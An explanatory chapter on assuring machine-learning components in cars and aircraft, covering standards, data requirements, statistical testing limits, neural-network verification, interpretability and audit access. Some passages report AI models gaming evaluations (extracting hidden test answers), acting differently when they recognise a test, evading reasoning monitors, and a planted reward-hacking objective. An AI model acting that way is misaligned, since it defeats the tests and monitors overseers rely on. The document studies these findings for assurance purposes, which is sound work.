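ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, less than two years after publishing it. The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably take over some of its content. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a certifier's blog post, says the committee planned to adapt Part 6 to machine learning. But ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which covers vocabulary, had only reached its second working draft by March 2026, and DIN still listed Part 6 as a working draft that summer.

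EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and would turn the concept papers' ideas into detailed specifications. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include that second proposal in the list of recent work it prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities.

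In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments on their draft standard and hoped to publish it in June 2026. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, later listed the end of that year instead. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so the first companies to use the standard won't have them.

### Who decides that the data are complete

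In Hawkins's example, a data set is complete if it contains every viable combination of the listed conditions. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which makes $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations. Covering each combination once for all 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 examples, but the whole collection has about 52,000 images. The real shortfall may be smaller, because some combinations are impossible and one image can show several signs. Someone also has to decide which combinations are viable, and ruling out enough of them could make almost any data set count as complete.

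Someone also has to choose what the list includes. Hawkins's version, simplified for the example, has no entry for snow, so a team could satisfy the requirement without any snowy images.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this with safety analysis, in which engineers look systematically for what the data might lack and add requirements to fill the gaps. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one method in which reviewers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. "No" might lead them to notice that the data have no pedestrians at night. The method helps reviewers search, but they can only find gaps that occur to them. EASA also relies on expert judgement, since it expects specialists to review whether the parameters that define the operating conditions are correct and complete.

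The developer decides first, and an assessor or regulator then decides whether to accept the developer's judgment. This is better than accepting data with no stated requirements, because an assessor with a written list can object that it omits snow. The list will still be incomplete, because nobody can write down every circumstance in which a pedestrian might appear. But the new standards use it to specify the data instead of the software, which at least makes it easier to extend.

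Even a precise data requirement may be a poor measure of quality. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a data set to contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. Their test correctly rejects a set of 9,000 images and a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled, but it would accept 10,000 labelled photographs of the same empty street. Real projects would have other rules to prevent this, but the example shows how easily a check can be made exact by measuring the wrong thing.

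Independence between data sets is easier to judge, because an assessor can check from the records how the data were split, without judging what the world contains. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against putting successive frames of one video into both the training and the test data, because the network would then be tested on near-copies of images it was trained on. Hawkins's team sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal tests. If the collection includes several frames of the same sign, the team should instead set aside all the images of particular signs or from particular journeys.

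### Whose numbers they are

ISO/PAS 8800 discusses metrics and thresholds and requires every test of an AI component to have a pass criterion, but it lets each project set the value. EASA likewise refers to a specified level of performance without fixing one for all systems. The 95 per cent, the 1.2 metres and the score of 0.90 all come from Hawkins's example, and another manufacturer could justify different values.

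A single error rate for every network would be too strict for some and too lax for others, because a detector with a radar beside it can safely miss more than one that works alone. But without a common rate, compliance is hard to interpret. Two certified detectors could have quite different error rates, and a buyer would have to read both assurance arguments to find out. NHTSA's braking rule avoids this problem by setting limits for the whole car.

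The developer's number should follow from a limit on the harm the vehicle may cause, as in the calculation from missed signs per 1,000 miles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and leaves that work to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper argues that these two standards do not provide the breakdown for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away but must take over on request. In such a car, a missed object may lead to a crash only if several other things also go wrong, and the errors of different sensors may be correlated.

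This objection is serious because every later step depends on the threshold set at the start. If that threshold was a guess, a team can collect its data carefully, test independently and meet the threshold, and still have an unsafe car. The team also may not be able to test on enough samples to demonstrate a very low error rate.

### What survives retraining

Manufacturers retrain networks often. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which cars on the road flag images with likely errors, people relabel them, and engineers train and release a new network. The loop is meant to improve safety, but each cycle replaces the network, which is the artifact the safety evidence is based on.

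TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the system's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. More data can also worsen performance on rare cases. If most new examples are of ordinary driving, training may favour these over unusual but critical ones. A flywheel that selects errors should reduce this danger, but only for errors the car can detect.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining a model and then validating, approving and releasing it again. The aviation draft avoids part of the problem of changing models by excluding networks that learn in service, so each released model is a fixed piece of software with its own evidence.

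Much of the old evidence remains useful. In the stop-sign example, the analysis of the vehicle's hazards still holds if the vehicle and its operating conditions are the same. So do the label checks on old images and the procedures for collecting new ones. The detection scores, the proof about haze and the reasons for choosing one candidate over another apply only to the old weights. A slightly higher average detection score would not replace them, since the new network might miss signs that the old one found.

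Retraining invalidates less of the process evidence, but artifact evidence is more informative about the network in the car. A manufacturer can rerun automated tests on every version, which is much cheaper than repeating the whole project. But if engineers see which verification images the network failed on and train the next version to handle them, those images effectively become training data, and a good score on them no longer shows how the network will perform on new roads. The independent team then has to collect more images, and a company that releases a new network every month will need a steady supply.

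## What testing a finished model can show

In a behavioural test, a tester gives the finished network an input, records the output and decides whether it was right. The tester doesn't have to read the weights, so the same test works on an opaque neural network and on a hand-written program. But it is hard to work out how much a run of right answers proves about untested inputs.

### How long a test has to be

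Suppose that a pedestrian detector may miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand. The tester shows it a random sample of $n$ pedestrians of the kind it will meet in use, and it finds every one. If its true chance of missing a pedestrian is $p$, and one miss does not make another more likely, the chance of this perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The tester chooses $n$ so that a detector right at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

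$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With $p$ at one in a thousand, the test needs about 3,000 pedestrians. If the detector finds them all, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit, meaning that a detector that doesn't meet it would pass at most one time in twenty. The share of passing detectors that are good enough can be higher or lower than 95 per cent, because it also depends on how many bad ones manufacturers submit.

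If the detector misses one pedestrian, the tester needs a total of about 4,700 pedestrians to make the same claim. Good detectors also often fail the test. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of finding all 3,000. One that misses pedestrians at a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours without a failure. If the system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This chance falls to 5% at about $t = 3/\lambda$, so the tester needs about that many failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$. The target for the most critical aircraft functions is $10^{-9}$ per hour, which would take three billion hours of testing, or about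 340,000 years on one unit. Testing a thousand units in parallel would still take about 340 years.

### Targets that no test can confirm

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

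Testers can repair each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement, but this approach can still require impractically long testing. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

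Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day in use and a tester can try ten a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second in use, so a tester can't try them much faster than that.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming independence at the required level would take about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save. The same problem affects the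 second detector that Salay and colleagues recommend for high ASILs. It should catch some of the pedestrians that the first one misses, but engineers cannot simply multiply the two miss rates to get the combined rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a tester starts with no strong opinion about a system, and it then runs for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failing is only about even. They note that engineers often cannot demonstrate that a system meets ultrahigh dependability requirements, even where they might be able to build one that does.

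This is largely why safety standards came to rely on process. But Littlewood and Strigini did not think good engineering practice could establish these failure rates either, even combined with testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

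The requirement for cars is less extreme, but testing still cannot meet it before a product goes on sale. Traffic crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, the developer with the most experience had logged about 1.3 million miles. Some of the comparisons they considered, such as showing a small improvement on human drivers, would take billions of miles or more.

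### What the calculation takes for granted

The $3/p$ rule holds only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in real use, the system does not change, and someone can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that they assume neither the car nor the conditions change. All these assumptions are doubtful for a pedestrian detector.

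SMIRK's tests use animated figures on a simulated rural road in clear daylight, so even a perfect result would not cover snow or darkness. Random sampling on real roads would be better, but it can fail to reveal a problem that affects few people. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and that a detector misses every wheelchair user but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is well within the limit of one in 1,000, and it would pass the 3,000-pedestrian test about three times in four. A tester could find the problem by testing the detector separately on wheelchair users, but only if the tester thought to do so.

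NHTSA's braking rule uses chosen scenarios rather than random ones, so a pass shows that the car can stop in those scenarios but does not give a failure rate for the road. Even small departures from a test can matter. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings. On one benchmark, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was different. Rewording mattered more than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

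Retraining also undermines the calculation, because each new network starts with no test record. If a manufacturer replaces the network every month in a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for two hours a day, each version runs for about 60,000 hours. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the manufacturer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the version fails less than once in 20,000 hours, which is far weaker than a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A network that never changes can also perform worse over time, for example when the camera lens gets scratched.

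Testers usually check a detector's answers against labels made by people. If a pedestrian in a dark coat is hard to see, the labeller and the detector may both miss them, and the test will record a correct result. A test can confirm a miss rate of one in a thousand only if labellers make this kind of mistake much less often than that.

Judging a finished model is harder still when the model can interfere with the test. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, tried to measure the longest software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and handled this cheating.

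### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with high average scores can still be unreliable. Its questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. There are 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. From these results, Kelly and colleagues calculated that if the five models tried each question four times, they would get all sixteen answers in a family right for only 86 per cent of families, on average.

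The score would have been even lower if errors occurred at random instead of concentrating on particular questions. With random errors, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would give sixteen right answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and got a question right four times out of four in 97.5 per cent of cases. Nearly all its errors therefore recur whenever someone repeats the question, like a systematic fault in ordinary software. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others.

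A tester can find a recurring error by asking a question once, but only if that question triggers the error. When one of the twelve best models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually got just one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A detector may likewise find a pedestrian in one photograph and miss the same person in a slightly different pose, so success on a few images of each kind is weak evidence about other images of that kind.

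Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Individual people also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. An AI model graded the answers. A second model audited those marked wrong and flagged only 3 per cent as possibly right. The audit did not include answers marked right, so it cannot show how often the grader accepted a wrong answer.

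About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. More reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for sixteen right answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions. A specialised pedestrian detector may make fewer perceptual errors than these general models, but its makers would have to show this with their own tests.

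### When the product behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report showed that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the engine software detected official tests from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the full emissions controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted this only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

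The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the car behaved that way only in the laboratory. A road test exposed the problem, which more of the same laboratory tests would not have done. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later found the routine in the engine's software. It compared the distance the car had covered over time with the profiles of known test cycles. If a manufacturer trained a neural network to do something similar, nobody could find such a routine by reading the weights.

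A pedestrian detector could perform better in tests than on the road even if its manufacturer is honest. NHTSA's tests use mannequins, and a network trained on many images of mannequins may detect them better than it detects people. An assessor can reduce this risk by varying the mannequins and the location without telling the manufacturer.

Language models can recognise tests without being designed to. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when researchers were testing it. Forkast reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, found statements about being tested in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

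The evidence has since become stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He concludes that OpenAI's future models in this line will always recognise tests unless the company changes course. The evidence doesn't go that far, but it would be unwise for a standard to assume the opposite.

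Recognising a test matters for safety only if the model then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this with a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the findings tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. But the comparison changed only one line of the prompt, so it is better evidence than a count of how often models mention tests.

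If a standard allowed cheating in at most 10 per cent of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass on this task when told it was being tested and fail when not told. More runs in which it was told would only give a more precise estimate of the 7 per cent cheating rate. Relying on behavioural tests alone therefore requires some reason to believe that the model behaves the same way in use.

Results of zero deserve particular care. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48 per cent. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

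Testers can make a test harder for a model to detect by building it from real use. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra from difficult requests made by actual users. Testers can also keep measuring after release, when the inputs are real, though by then a failure can hurt someone. Researchers are also trying to look inside the network for signs that it has detected a test.

### Why tests are still worth requiring

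Passing a test is statistical evidence, but a single failure can be enough to reject a model. If a car hits the child mannequin at a speed where the rule requires it to stop, the assessor can reject the car without a theory of neural networks, regardless of how many review records there are.

Tests also let people compare products. Kelly and colleagues could rank 18 models from three companies because they gave every model the same questions. Buyers cannot compare products this way using assurance arguments under ISO/PAS 8800, because each developer sets its own thresholds.

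A test of behaviour also remains usable when the technology changes. NHTSA's rule applies equally to an end-to-end driving network, SMIRK's mix of learned and hand-written parts, and a system with no learned parts.

If the assumptions hold, testing a detector on a few thousand varied pedestrians is enough to check a modest target, such as missing no more than one pedestrian in a thousand. Testing can therefore support a claim about a detector whose errors a driver or another system will usually catch. It cannot establish that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles before anyone has driven it that far.

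### Crash counts from driverless cars

Some fleets have now driven far enough for researchers to measure the more common harms directly. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. The human benchmark is also partly estimated, because people do not report every minor crash, but differences this large would be hard to explain by under-reporting alone.

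Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in about 44 injuries and 0.6 deaths. That distance is enough to clearly show a large reduction in injuries, but not in deaths. The estimate for serious injuries is also less precise than the one for all injuries because it is based on fewer crashes.

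Waymo updated its software repeatedly while its cars were driving these miles, so the injury figures describe the company's fleet over several years better than they describe the version now on the road. The figures are also averages, which can hide specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into such incidents in Austin, Texas. Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so this fault could recur many times without appearing in the injury figures.

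## What inspecting a model's internals can show

Even a long behavioural test leaves most possible inputs untried, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An assessor who has the weights can also use formal verification to prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a region. They can also draw on interpretability research, which tries to explain what the network's internal parts compute in terms a person can understand.

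### A proof about one neuron

Take a network with a single neuron. It receives the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3)$$

The network reports a pedestrian if $y$ is above 0.1. For an image with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, $y$ is 0.5, so it reports one. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1, a tester could never try every combination of pixel values. But $y$ is lowest when the first pixel is as dark as possible and the second as bright as possible, which gives $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. This is still above 0.1, which proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every combination.

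If the noise can reach 0.2, the lowest sum is $2(0.4) - 0.6 - 0.3 = -0.1$, and $y$ becomes 0. The proof fails, but the calculation gives a counterexample, because the network misses the pedestrian at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.6$.

In a larger network, a verifier can compute the range of each neuron layer by layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. Suppose two neurons always have equal outputs between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of −1 to 1.

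An exact method considers two cases for each neuron, either passing on its sum or outputting zero. For any combination of cases, the network is linear and standard algorithms can handle it. But each neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 300 neurons give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle.

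*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. The paper tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers describing two aircraft, such as their distance and speeds, and scores five possible instructions. Engineers wanted to prove, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, though some of the proofs took days and others never finished.

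### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a routine benchmark, with a time limit of about two minutes each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

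Verifiers may not be able to handle 94 per cent of the networks in use, because the competitors vote on which benchmarks to include, and the people who propose a benchmark often simplify the network first. One benchmark uses a detector from the YOLO family, like SMIRK's, but its proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 pixels square. The largest network has 138 million parameters, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's, but it appears in only 18 problems, and some of those allow just one pixel to change. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 problems based on nine photographs.

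Training a network to be provably robust can also make it less accurate. In one set of networks trained to make proofs easier, the smaller network for noise of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 83.5 per cent of undisturbed images correctly. A verifier could prove that it stayed correct under this noise for 66.0 per cent of images, and ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. The same design trained to withstand 8 steps classified only 57.2 per cent of undisturbed images correctly. A standard that required a lot of provable robustness could therefore make cars' detectors less accurate in ordinary conditions.

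Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such result, while an unfinished tool had 955. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a verifier's conclusion that no counterexample exists is much harder. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

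Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. When a network only narrowly satisfies or violates a property, rounding can decide whether it passes. The organisers therefore checked all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. A carmaker would need to know that the proof also holds for the chip in the car.

### Why no proof covers all pedestrians

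Most of these problems concern robustness. If $x_0$ is a recorded image and $F$ is the network, the property is usually

$$F(x) = F(x_0)\quad\text{whenever } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

This is an invariant, a type of partial specification that Salay and Czarnecki recommend. It does not define what a pedestrian is, because a person has already decided what $x_0$ shows.

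A proof that the network detects all pedestrians would have to begin "for every image $x$ that shows a pedestrian", and nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels. Faster computers will not help, because the verifier needs a formal condition to check. Engineers also cannot build up the condition from robustness proofs for individual photographs. If the pedestrian takes half a step, many pixels change by far more than $\varepsilon$, so the proof for the first photograph does not cover the second.

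Some benchmarks try to cover physical changes instead of noise. One models a camera moving in a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a trained image generator, which takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every setting within a small range. This turns "a car about ten metres ahead" into a formula, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator is another network with unreadable weights.

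ACAS Xu's inputs were quantities like distance and speed, so engineers could write down which situations were dangerous. Formal verification is therefore more useful for a network that controls steering using measured positions than for one that recognises objects.

### Proofs for ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs show, for example, that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Work like this used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

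The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so an assessor does not have to trust the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but points out that someone still has to trust the mathematical description of the processor and operating system. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles also thinks some software is less like an engine, whose job engineers can clearly specify, than like a car seat, which has no formula for being good. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the competition's benchmarks support their point.

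"No memory errors" is a useful property because it means the same thing for nearly every program, whatever its purpose. Engineers can prove that the code running a pedestrian detector has no memory errors, but the detector can still output "no pedestrian" for every image.

Cheap proofs could nevertheless change the standards for the rest of the car. Part 6 of ISO 26262 does not highly recommend formal verification at any ASIL, probably in part because proofs were so expensive when the committee wrote its tables. If an AI system can produce the proofs in days, a committee could require them for the braking logic and for any conventional safety system that runs alongside the network. This would strengthen the artifact evidence for ordinary code, where process-based standards already worked fairly well, but the network would remain a problem.

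### What researchers can read in a network

Interpretability doesn't require a complete specification, because researchers can look for whatever the network has learned. They typically collect the inputs that make a neuron respond most strongly, study how its output affects later layers, and describe what it does. They can test the description by using it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. In a pedestrian detector, this might reveal a neuron that responds to zebra crossings and raises the score for "pedestrian", which would help explain why the detector passed some of its tests.

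For years, most researchers thought that studying individual neurons was a poor way to find out what a network represents. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the first network's activity into a longer list of features, each ideally representing one concept.

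Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata finds that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the design. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, when positive and negative responses are counted separately.

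The claim is controversial. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Both sides could be partly right, since researchers could understand most of a model's parts without understanding how they work together.

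*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the same company, gives the claim more support. It reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time, and that people can describe them concisely and predict when they will respond. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active part of each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

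inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still grew. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An inspector would therefore have much more to read in a large model, even if every neuron had a clear description.

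Connections between neurons can also mislead an assessor. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that do nothing useful or even do harm. Two parts of a network can be strongly connected even if they never act together on real data. An assessor who reads weights like lines of code could waste time on such a connection, or dismiss it and be wrong about an unusual input that activates both parts.

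Some results are already useful for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, part of Anthropic's November work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted during retraining. They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An assessor could not easily learn this without looking inside the model, because a behavioural test would show only that the model no longer answers the questions.

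However, the same neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers that developers had trained on labelled examples, so a part of the network that people can describe is not necessarily the best detector.

Anthropic's main interpretability team used to aim at fully understanding how networks work, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Tools that examine a model's internal activity already support some of the company's monitoring, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*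 (2025).

A standard should not treat tools for inspecting a model's internals as sufficient for certification if the people who build those tools do not rely on them as the main defence.

### An audit with a planted objective

In the best-known experiment on what deeper access adds, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) gave a language model an objective it was not supposed to have, then asked teams of researchers to find it.

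Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers and sometimes scores bad ones too highly. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on documents describing such errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it belongs. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

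Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find it.

This is some evidence for giving auditors more access, but it is little evidence about the value of weights in particular. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to elicit behavior that would expose the model's objective. The training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited, which gave a strong clue to any auditor who found them. There might be no such documents if an objective emerged by accident from ordinary data. Only one team had restricted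 access, so its failure could also be partly bad luck.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. The main ones are:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Test behaviour |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients | Search for failures more efficiently, interpret the model, retrain a copy |
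| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results | Examine development and choose better tests |

Gradients show how a small change in each pixel would alter the output. A tester can use them to calculate which changes are most likely to make a detector miss a pedestrian, instead of looking for failures largely by trial and error. Retraining a copy of the model can show whether supposedly forgotten knowledge quickly comes back. Outside-the-box access provides mostly process evidence, so Casper and colleagues are asking for more evidence about both the process and the artifact. They also want auditors to publish what access they had, because a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from a deeper search.

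*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the system, because such access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper sets only a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so its position is compatible with the view that rigorous audits need deeper access.

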